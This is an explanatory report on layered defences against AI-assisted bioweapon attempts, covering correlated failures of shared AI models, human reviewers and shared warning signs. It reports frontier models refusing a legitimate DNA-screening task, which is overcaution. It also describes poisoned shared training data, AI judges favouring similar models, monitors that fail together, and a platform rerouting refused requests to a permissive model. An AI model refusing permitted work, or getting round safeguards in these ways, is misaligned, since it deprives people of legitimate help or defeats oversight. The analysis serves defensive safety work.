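Layers that share a model can fail together in three ways. The first is a shared blind spot, where the model misses the same attack in each layer. In cybersecurity, the damage depends on which model the attacker uses. If attackers and defenders use the same one, neither will find the flaws it misses, unless the attacker has another way to find them. A different model may find some of those flaws, so patching with Claude should protect best against attackers who also rely on Claude.

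Layers can also lose access to the model together, because of an outage or a change in the developer's policy. Acelas and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their trial because both often refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns. The older Claude Sonnet 4 performed it. If a DNA supplier had built its customer checks on the older model and then upgraded, the AI company's safeguard could have stopped those checks from working.

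The effect of a model outage on security depends on what each layer does when the model stops responding. If the layers let everything through, the outage defeats them all at once, just as theft of the weights defeats model gating. If they hold every request until the model returns, no extra attacks get through, but legitimate customers have to wait.

The third shared failure is tampering or a faulty update. Ghanem argues that someone who plants corrupt data in a shared training set could affect the AI that writes code, the AI that defends it and the AI that tests it. He treats the claim that all three would fail together as a hypothesis because nobody has measured it directly.

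Even an ordinary change of model version can go unnoticed. When Yang requested a particular Claude model as a judge, an earlier version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered each call. Anyone who had measured the requested model's miss rate but did not keep that record would have applied the wrong rate to those batches.

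### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An outage in 2024 showed how far one supplier's mistake can spread. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft figure reported in Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

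CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the update required the program to examine and the 20 it received. The computer crashed when the program tried to read the missing input.

Several of CrowdStrike's own checks missed this, for related reasons. The tests and the four earlier updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. The software that validated each update wrongly assumed that all 21 items would be present. CrowdStrike released the July update partly because it trusted the validator and the earlier updates had worked. Those successes were weak evidence, because none of the earlier updates had made the program read the 21st item.

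Customers had a safeguard too, because they could run a slightly older version of CrowdStrike's main program. But the faulty file affected every version released since February, and customers couldn't similarly control when such files arrived. CrowdStrike has since begun sending these files to small groups first and letting customers decide when to accept them. If a first group of 1% of the affected machines had revealed the fault, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

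The comparison with foundation models is imperfect. CrowdStrike says the faulty file was separate from the AI in its product. The outage disabled one layer at many organisations, whereas a fault in a shared model could disable several layers protecting against the same attack. A faulty model might also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it may start missing one kind of attack while otherwise working normally.

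### How similar different models' mistakes are

Buying models from different companies protects against many shared outages and updates, but may do less about shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only two to seven percentage points, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more often, even when from different companies.

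These percentages cannot be used directly to calculate a joint miss rate, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happened. A safeguard that either blocks or allows can miss an attack only by allowing it, so two safeguards that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to what a designer of layers needs:

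similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. For two layers that either block or allow attacks and have the same miss rate, the score equals the correlation φ used earlier.

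Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge answers from others, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For instance, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A company that used its current safeguard model to choose a second one might therefore pick one that makes similar mistakes.

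This is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about Gemini's results in screening DNA customers. Acelas and colleagues had another Gemini model grade the quality of each screener's sources, although a person graded the checks behind the 90.2% figure.

Shared mistakes can also harm innocent people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers' choices had been independent. Similarly, a legitimate researcher could be turned away by every DNA supplier because their AIs all flagged the researcher as suspicious for the same reason.

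Evidence from programming suggests that better models don't always fail more alike. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of the others. One reason may be that the strongest models avoid simple mistakes that weaker models share. For one problem, for example, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

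So it is unclear whether AI safeguards will fail in more similar ways as they improve. Answering multiple-choice questions and writing short programs are not much like screening for attacks, and all three studies used models well behind the best available now.

### Quality and diversity in AI-written programs

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a new version of Knight and Leveson's experiment, shows how diversity can help. It replaced the students with 23 AI models working through five coding tools in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the entry test and went on to the million random tests.

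Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of these programs had made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took the majority's answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of the failures. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed, so any one of them would have beaten the average group, but nobody knew this before running the tests.

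Nogueira and colleagues also found that quality can matter more than diversity. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. But the best pairing of two models solved 97% of problems, slightly less than the 98% that the better of the two solved alone.

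When programs decide by vote, weak ones can overrule a good one. That can't happen if any layer can block an attack by itself, but a company that can afford only one check still has to choose between the best model and one that differs from the model used in other layers.

### When a weaker but different check is better

Suppose an AI company and a DNA supplier both use the best available model for their checks (invented figures, as in the other worked examples below). Each check misses 10% of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is 0.4. The joint miss rate is

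0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046, or 4.6%

Of the attacks that get past the AI company, the supplier's check therefore misses 46%. Any replacement that is independent of the AI company's check has to beat that 46%, not the 10% that the current check misses on average. If both layers have miss rate p and correlation φ, then

break-even miss rate of an independent replacement = p + φ × (1 − p)

A replacement that shares some blind spots with the AI company's check has to be more accurate:

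| Correlation between the replacement and the AI company's check | Highest miss rate at which the replacement breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 10% |

In Yang's tests, the rule filter's correlation with the AI judges was near zero, while different companies' chat models missed many of the same cases. If DNA checks behave similarly, a simple rule could be a better choice than the best model even if it were much less accurate, but a rival company's general model would have to be nearly as accurate as the best one.

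If some attackers plan without AI, they bypass the AI company's check and face only the supplier's, so the supplier's own miss rate matters more. If a fifth of attackers do this, an independent replacement is worth using only if it misses less than about 20% of attacks, instead of 46%. If half do, the limit is about 13%. This favours using the best model in any layer that often has to work alone, even if other layers already use it.

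A failure of the common model that disables both layers has the opposite effect. If every attacker faces both layers and such a failure affects 1% of attacks, the joint miss rate rises from 4.6% to 5.6%. The break-even point for an independent replacement rises from 46% to 51%, because the replacement would still work during that failure.

Without a shared model, some suppliers may not check customers at all. Acelas and colleagues report that no country explicitly requires DNA suppliers to screen customers, and cite a cost of £73 to check the customer behind a flagged order, compared with £0.53 to screen the sequence. In the example, the joint miss rate would be 10% without a second check, more than double the 4.6% with the shared model.

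### Choosing the remedy

Keeping a second company's model ready as a backup protects well against an outage, a withdrawal of access or a faulty update. It protects less well against blind spots and corrupt training data because, as Ghanem notes, companies train on much of the same public material. The backup also needs regular testing on the actual task. Otherwise, a DNA supplier could switch to it in an emergency and find that it refuses to check customers.

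Simple rules are likely to have different blind spots from an AI model. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes DNA suppliers' sequence checks as comparisons with curated lists. These checks require no general AI model, so they would still work if one failed. Ghanem considers the main weakness of such fixed tools to be that they catch only the kinds of problem they were designed to catch.

A physical check can limit the damage when software misses a failure. For instance, a supplier could ship flagged orders only to an institution's registered laboratory, whatever the AI concluded about the customer. That would stop an impostor at another address but not a dishonest employee at the laboratory.

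Ghanem proposes a direct test for whether a model that writes software patches and a model that checks them share blind spots. Testers compare how often the checker misses flaws introduced by the patch-writing model with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If the checker misses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, three times as many of the patch-writing model's flaws get through as the 10% rate would suggest. Repeating the test after each update would show whether the gap had changed.

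In the DNA trial, human experts were about as accurate as Gemini, but they are expensive. Replacing the AI with people would make sense if the supplier could afford them and their mistakes were less correlated with the AI company's. Having people review the AI's report is cheaper, but they may accept its mistakes. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but they would then have to repeat part of the search, which would reduce the savings.

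## People who check each other's work

A DNA supplier that does not want an AI model to decide alone can have two people check each flagged customer. In an independent double-check, the second person repeats the whole task without seeing the first person's answer. If each person found 70% of the dangerous orders and their misses were independent, together they would find 91%. Cymek (2024) gives the same figures in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but warns that people who share a task this way are rarely independent.

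People who check each other's work can miss the same errors, partly because people, like AI models, find some cases harder than others. They may also put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person does less because others are also responsible. Psychologists call this social loafing when it lowers the effort people put into shared work.

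A pair can tolerate some loafing and still do better than one person. If somebody working alone misses a fraction m of attacks, and each member of a pair misses a fraction q, the pair's joint miss rate is q² when their misses are independent. The pair is better only if q² is less than m, so

break-even miss rate for each member of a pair = √m

If a person finds 90% of attacks when working alone, adding a second checker stops helping once each of them finds only 68%, assuming they miss attacks independently. For a person who finds 99% alone, that point is 90%. If the two tend to miss the same attacks, a smaller drop is enough to cancel the benefit.

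### Bystanders in an emergency

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students overheard what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some believed they were the only witness, and others believed that one or four other people had also heard it. According to Psych Web's *Bystander apathy*, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness responded, compared with 31% of those who thought there were four others.

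If five witnesses each have an independent 31% chance of responding, at least one will respond 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the time, which would have left the victim no safer than with one witness.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviews the many studies that followed and describes the same general pattern, that people are less likely to help when others are present. But the size of the effect varies a great deal. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was large and looked dangerous, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help.

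If two people each had a 6% chance of helping, the woman would have about a 12% chance of getting help, compared with 50% with one witness. With the dangerous man, her chance would rise from 44% with one person to 64% with two. Having other people present reduced helping most when the emergency looked minor. This is worrying for people who review flagged conversations or DNA orders, since few of those look like emergencies. But reviewers, unlike bystanders, are paid to respond, so studies of people at work are a better guide.

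### Two people watching the same machine

In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some checked alone and others shared the job with a partner. Participants who expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these pairs did no better than one person.

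If partners missed failures independently, a 25% loss would cancel the benefit of a partner only for monitors who found at least 89% of failures when working alone. Monitors who found fewer must also have tended to miss the same failures as their partners.

A third group also had partners, but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did find more failures than one person. This is the most useful result in the study, because it suggests that employers can prevent much of the loafing cheaply.

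### Inspecting after somebody else

Many safeguards work in sequence, with a second person reviewing a case after the first has finished. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested this arrangement with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 images for a letter E hidden in visual noise, and only a tenth of the images contained one.

In the blind version, the second inspector saw none of the first inspector's work. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two inspectors as good as the solo ones would have found 64% if their misses were independent. The pairs did better because their members each found slightly more targets (50% and 46%) than solo inspectors did, though this difference could be due to chance. At those higher rates, pairs with independent misses would have found 73%, so the blind pairs' misses were close to independent, with slightly more overlap than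 expected.

In the open version, the second inspector saw marks on the images that seemed to come from a partner but that Cymek had scripted. The script marked every target correctly for the first three-quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, about the same as the 36% that people working alone found, and pairs found 67%.

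Seeing a colleague's answers did little damage here, which I would not have predicted from the earlier monitoring study. Part of the reason may be that the second inspectors noticed when the marks stopped, since they searched slightly more of each image in the last quarter. A real partner who misses one target in ten gives no such clue. Cymek also describes experiments with Manzey in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had three jobs at once. Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a very reliable partner cut their own checks substantially, while those who could not see the verdicts did not. Reviewers with a long queue and other duties are probably more like the people in the chemical plant.

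### Inspecting after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot marked every defect for three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The students who followed the robot therefore missed 34% of the defects that got past it, compared with 15% for those working alone. The robot missed about 5% of all defects. If students working after it had still missed only 15% of those, the robot and student together would have missed 0.8% of all defects, but they missed 1.8%.

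The students who followed the robot spent as much time on each board as the others, looked at as much of it, and rated their own effort just as highly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked without paying full attention. If that is right, a company cannot tell from its logs whether reviewers are still checking properly, because the logs record only how long each case was open and which pages the reviewer viewed.

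The study is small, and its result rests on five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. Even with less attention, the students caught two-thirds of what the robot missed, so the human check was well worth having.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have relied on double-checks for decades, especially for high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether this prevents mistakes. The review found 13 studies, few of them randomised, according to Patient Safety Solutions. There was not enough evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking, according to Patient Safety Learning's 2020 summary of the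 same title. Most of the studies that compared the two did not establish whether the second check was independent.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that campaigns against drug errors, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent checks, used judiciously. Both positions are reasonable. A lack of good studies does not show that the checks fail, but it does leave safety planners without a miss rate to use in their calculations.

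*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. Most nurses carried out the required double-checks but rarely did so independently, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. The checks were usually "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Primed checks made little difference to the number or severity of errors compared with a single check.

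In an observational study, errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. Voluntary checks may work better because people take them seriously, or nurses may have had time for them on quieter shifts, when they would have made fewer errors anyway.

Compliance figures are therefore weak evidence of protection. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a documented check may not have been independent. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. An auditor who looked only at the signatures on those children's wards would have counted a second layer of protection that barely existed.

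In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, looking for the three to five cancers in every thousand cases. The studies that Cymek cites give only mixed support to the common view that the second reader helps. Some found a small gain in cancers detected, others found none, and another concluded that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. One study compared blind and open second readings, and the blind ones detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. None of the studies measured effort, so they cannot show whether loafing kept the gains small.

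### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out the three ways in which Sagan thought this could happen:

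- **Common failures.** A fourth engine makes it less likely that an aircraft loses all power, but more likely that some engine catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Likewise, each new guard might be working for the attackers.
- **Shirking.** Guards who know that others are on duty become less vigilant.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has a chance e of stopping the attack, then

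chance that the force stops the attack = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard University, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). He points out that nobody had measured the 15%, and that the result changes completely if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table applies the formula to the three versions.

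| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In all three versions, a second guard improves security, but the versions differ on the effect of adding more. Bunn finds Sagan's version the least plausible, because people with long experience protecting such sites employ large numbers of guards.

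More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay. It would have enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with anything that could cause a catastrophe. It would also be less vulnerable to a traitor, who would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but may not matter much among 20.

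This last point does not apply to every safeguard. A traitor in a gunfight leaves the defenders with one gun fewer, but an AI company employee who can copy the model's weights can do the full damage however many honest colleagues there are. The two-person rule helps there if no single event can defeat both people. Bunn and Sagan's later joint paper, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and took £26 million.

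Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation of a country that keeps hiring guards until it feels safe. Infiltration made security fall as the number of guards grew, because managers could not supervise them all. Shirking alone wasted money but did not reverse the security gains from adding guards, though this result depends heavily on the assumption that no guard ever loses more than 45% of their effectiveness. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains either, but it used up the safety margin, so infiltration could do more harm. Security recovered when the country expanded its capacity to supervise guards as it hired more of them.

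Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. One guard can seldom fully replace another the way a spare pump can replace a broken one. Sagan did not advise against hiring guards. At a 2017 event (CISAC, *Insider Threats*, 2017), he said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. Sagan's argument is best used as a list of things to measure before counting a second person as a second layer of protection.

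### Reviewers and customer screeners

The studies above involved students, nurses, radiologists and guards, not the people who review misuse at AI companies or check customers at DNA suppliers, so the size of any loafing in those jobs is a guess. The conditions are not encouraging, though, because real attacks are very rare among the cases these people see, and Cymek cites research showing that people who search for rare targets often miss them. The reviewers also usually check cases that a machine has already assessed, and the machine is right most of the time.

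The cheapest arrangement in the DNA trial, in which Gemini gathered the information and a person made the final decision, resembles the circuit-board experiment. A supplier that measured its staff's miss rate before buying such a tool should not assume the rate will stay the same. An AI company faces a similar problem when a reviewer sees a classifier's score before reading the conversation. A low score may make the reviewer more likely to miss misuse, just as the students were more likely to miss defects on unmarked circuit boards.

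Organisations can also rely too much on one another, like the hospital that declined a security upgrade because access restrictions already stopped most attacks. As an invented example, suppose an AI developer and a DNA supplier would each miss 10% of attacks if they believed themselves to be the last line of defence. If their failures were independent, together they would miss 1%. If each relies on the other and lets its miss rate rise to 30%, the joint rate is 9% even with independent failures, hardly better than the 10% missed by one careful organisation. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses, the joint rate is 11%, worse than one careful organisation alone.

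Two honest organisations can also leave a job undone because each believes the other is doing it. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Nidal Hasan, an American army major who had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist abroad. The San Diego and Washington offices of a counterterrorism task force each thought the other was monitoring his further messages, so neither did. In November 2009 Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Nobody can say whether monitoring would have prevented the attack, but it would have been a mistake to count the two offices as two layers of protection, since neither was watching his messages.

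Overcompensation is harder to spot because the decision behind it can be sensible. Suppose a second check cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%, and the developer then opens a risky feature to ten times as many attackers, so that as many attacks succeed as before. The developer may still be right to open the feature if legitimate users gain enough from it, but it can't claim that the second check made the public safer.

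### Blind checks

Blind checking has decent support. It did not reduce effort in either the mammogram or the chemical-plant experiments, and the open checks on the children's wards achieved little. Software can enforce blind checking by hiding the first reviewer's decision, and the AI's, until the second reviewer has entered their own.

Blind double-checking takes more work, because the second person has to repeat the whole search, and it produces more false alarms. In the mammogram experiments, second inspectors who saw a partner's marks made an average of 0.4 false alarms each over the 320 images, against 1.6 for people working alone. Blind pairs made 3.0 between them. Most organisations therefore have reason to reserve blind double-checks for the most dangerous requests and orders. If a hospital or supplier demands two signatures on everything, every second check will probably be made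 by someone who has already seen the first person's answer.

### Named responsibility

People worked as hard in pairs as alone when they expected feedback on their own results. The open mammogram experiment provides weak support for this. Inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

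Showing the first reviewer's answer to the second may make the first reviewer more careful but the second less careful. One solution is to hide the first answer until the second reviewer has finished, then compare the two with each reviewer's name attached. Organisations can do the equivalent by agreeing in writing who watches which customer or account. Drafting such an agreement would have exposed the misunderstanding over Hasan.

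### Planted test cases

Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. This makes targets less rare, which should help screeners notice the real ones, and it shows how many they miss. AI companies and DNA suppliers could do the same with harmless test conversations and orders.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a screener examines 100 orders a day and one order in 10,000 is dangerous. The screener would see a dangerous order about once every 100 working days. Planting one test order a day adds 1% to the work and gives the supplier 100 results after 100 days. If the screener missed 20 of the tests, the true miss rate for such orders is probably between about 13% and 29%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is much more informative than a signature.

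Tests can also reveal checks that people don't carry out fully or that don't work as expected. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted medication hazards, participants typically spotted or avoided six of the eight hazards but carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Bunn and Sagan describe a manufacturer of radiation detectors that gave a security expert a radioactive sample, confident that its equipment would detect it. The expert carried the sample through undetected three times out of five.

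To test how two reviewers perform together, a company can use the method from the mammogram experiment and send the second reviewer dangerous cases that the first appears to have approved. The share of these cases that the second reviewer misses is the conditional miss rate that the chain rule requires. If reviewers miss 15% of planted cases when they work alone and 34% when a colleague or an AI appears to have approved them, the second review catches 66% of the dangerous cases that get past the first, rather than 85%.

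The tests have to be hard to recognise. Bunn notes that guards in mock attacks on nuclear plants know when the exercise is happening, so these exercises cannot measure how much guards shirk on an ordinary night. Someone also has to withdraw each test before it leads to a closed account or a call to the police. Because testers can plant only the kinds of attack they have thought of, a good score on planted cases is weak evidence that checkers would catch a new kind.

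## Sharing warning signs between AI developers, DNA suppliers and police

An AI developer and a DNA supplier can each notice something odd about the same customer and do nothing, because one warning sign is rarely enough to act on. If they compared what they had seen, both might decide differently. Sharing warning signs is therefore one way to build a superadditive defence, in which the chance that every layer misses a threat is lower than the product of their separate miss rates.

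### Combining weak signs

Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous (an invented figure, as in the other worked examples below). The AI developer's monitoring flags some customers and the DNA supplier's checks flag some, and each flag is 100 times likelier for a dangerous customer than for a harmless one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a flag on the odds that the customer is dangerous:

odds after a sign = odds before it × (chance of the sign if dangerous / chance of the sign if harmless)

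The odds that the customer is dangerous start at 1 to 999,999. One flag multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the chance to about 1 in 10,000. A flag from the other company multiplies the odds by 100 again, which raises the chance to about 1 in 100. A third sign that is 50 times more likely for a dangerous customer than for a harmless one, perhaps an unusual purchase of laboratory equipment, raises it to about 1 in 3.

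A company that refused every customer with a single flag would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the chance that a customer intends harm is 1 in 100, a call to the customer's institution is reasonable, and if it is 1 in 3, the police would want to know the same day.

### Virologists and other honest experts

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the warning signs are unrelated both among dangerous customers and among harmless ones. Among harmless customers they are usually related, because people who ask an AI model about viruses often also order viral DNA for their work.

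Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and each flag catches 50% of dangerous customers and 0.5% of harmless ones. One harmless customer in 1,000 is a virologist, whose work sets off each flag 50% of the time. Other harmless customers set off each flag 0.45% of the time. Among a million customers, about 250 virologists and 20 other harmless people get both flags, and the one dangerous customer has a 25% chance of getting both. A customer with both flags therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous (0.25 / 270.5).

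| Signs | Chance of danger if signs are unrelated | Chance of danger with virologists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One flag | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both flags | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Both flags and a third sign that virologists also show | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,000 |

This is Eckhardt and Lee's result about hard inputs, applied to false alarms. A few harmless people show every sign, so the third sign adds almost nothing, though it looked powerful. A different third sign, one that virologists showed no more often than other harmless customers, would raise the chance to about 1 in 23. A delivery address that is not a laboratory might be such a sign. Anyone designing a shared system should look first for signs that honest experts rarely show.

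### Deciding whom to investigate

A chance of 1 in 1,100 is far too low to justify a refusal, but investigators can still use it to decide where to start. In the example, each company flags about 5,000 customers a year. Suppose each has the staff to investigate 500 of them, and its investigators recognise any dangerous customer they investigate.

If the companies work separately, each flags half of the dangerous customers and investigates a random tenth of those it flags, so each misses 95% of dangerous customers and together they miss 90%. If they pool their flags, their staff can first investigate all 270 customers flagged by both, which catches 25% of the dangerous customers. The other 730 investigations go to customers with one flag and catch about another 4%. The joint miss rate falls to 71%, with the same flags and the same number of staff.

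Without any virologists, the figure would be 70%. The presence of honest experts makes the evidence against any one customer much weaker, but pooling warning signs is still almost as useful for choosing which customers to look at.

Pooling works only if the companies can tell that two flags belong to the same person. If 40% of dangerous customers use the same identity with both companies, requiring flags from both finds 10% of dangerous customers instead of 25%. Honest customers have no reason to use two identities, so the people missed because of poor matching are mostly those the system is meant to find.

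### What organisations share now

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows what an AI developer can see. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they intended to work at a military institute. The other cases involved bird flu, relatives of smallpox, animal venoms and toxins.

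Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names because publishing them could put the scientists in danger. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a conversation seldom shows which one the scientist wants. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers involved are like the virologists in the worked example, except that nobody knows how many of them intend harm.

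A DNA supplier's flag might not have been conclusive either, because virus laboratories normally order viral DNA. In the bird flu case, Anthropic thinks the group probably had physical access to samples of the virus, so it may have had little need to order viral DNA. Sharing warning signs should help most against customers with no ties to a laboratory, and least against state programmes that employ virologists.

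In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The warning mattered to the other companies because the scientists' platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. But a warning about an account loses its value quickly when accounts are easy to replace, and the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of the ban.

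The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Its brief on biological safeguards suggests that developers could also share threat intelligence about possible misuse of AI with DNA suppliers. That would help suppliers improve their checks, but they would still not know if somebody else had flagged a particular customer.

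DNA suppliers report suspicious orders to the government. A 2024 US framework asked them to do this and to keep order records for at least three years, according to guidance from Rutgers University. Other suppliers and AI developers learn of these reports only if officials pass them on.

RAND's proposal to pool the warning signs that all these organisations see would go further. The closest thing to this now being built is probably a shared credential for researchers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, describes a system in which researchers prove their legitimacy once and then use the credential with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. This would spare honest customers repeated checks, and it could reveal a pattern across companies that no single check would show. It would also make it easier to match a customer's records between two companies,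 since both would see the same credential.

### Purchases split between suppliers

The clearest case for pooling records is a purchase split across several suppliers so that no single order looks dangerous. Suppose each of three suppliers, seeing only its own order, would miss 95% of such purchases. Multiplying these rates gives an 86% chance that all three would miss one. If a check on the combined records missed only 10%, nearly all of the protection would come from combining them.

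IFP reports that work on a clearinghouse for such orders has begun but that much remains to be done. Short pieces of DNA are the hardest part because up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and each piece gives less evidence of its purpose.

The clearinghouse would be much less effective if some suppliers didn't join. If a purchase is split among three suppliers at random and 80% of suppliers contribute records, the pool will contain all three parts 51% of the time (0.8³). If half contribute, that falls to 12.5%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because part of a purchase may be enough to raise suspicion.

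IFP found a similar pattern in a model of ordinary gene-length orders, where an attacker may be deterred, caught, or refused and free to try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefit grew rapidly beyond 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds some of the projects they recommend, and the results depend on their assumptions about deterrence and arrest. The general pattern is still plausible, because an attacker can easily avoid screening when few suppliers screen orders.

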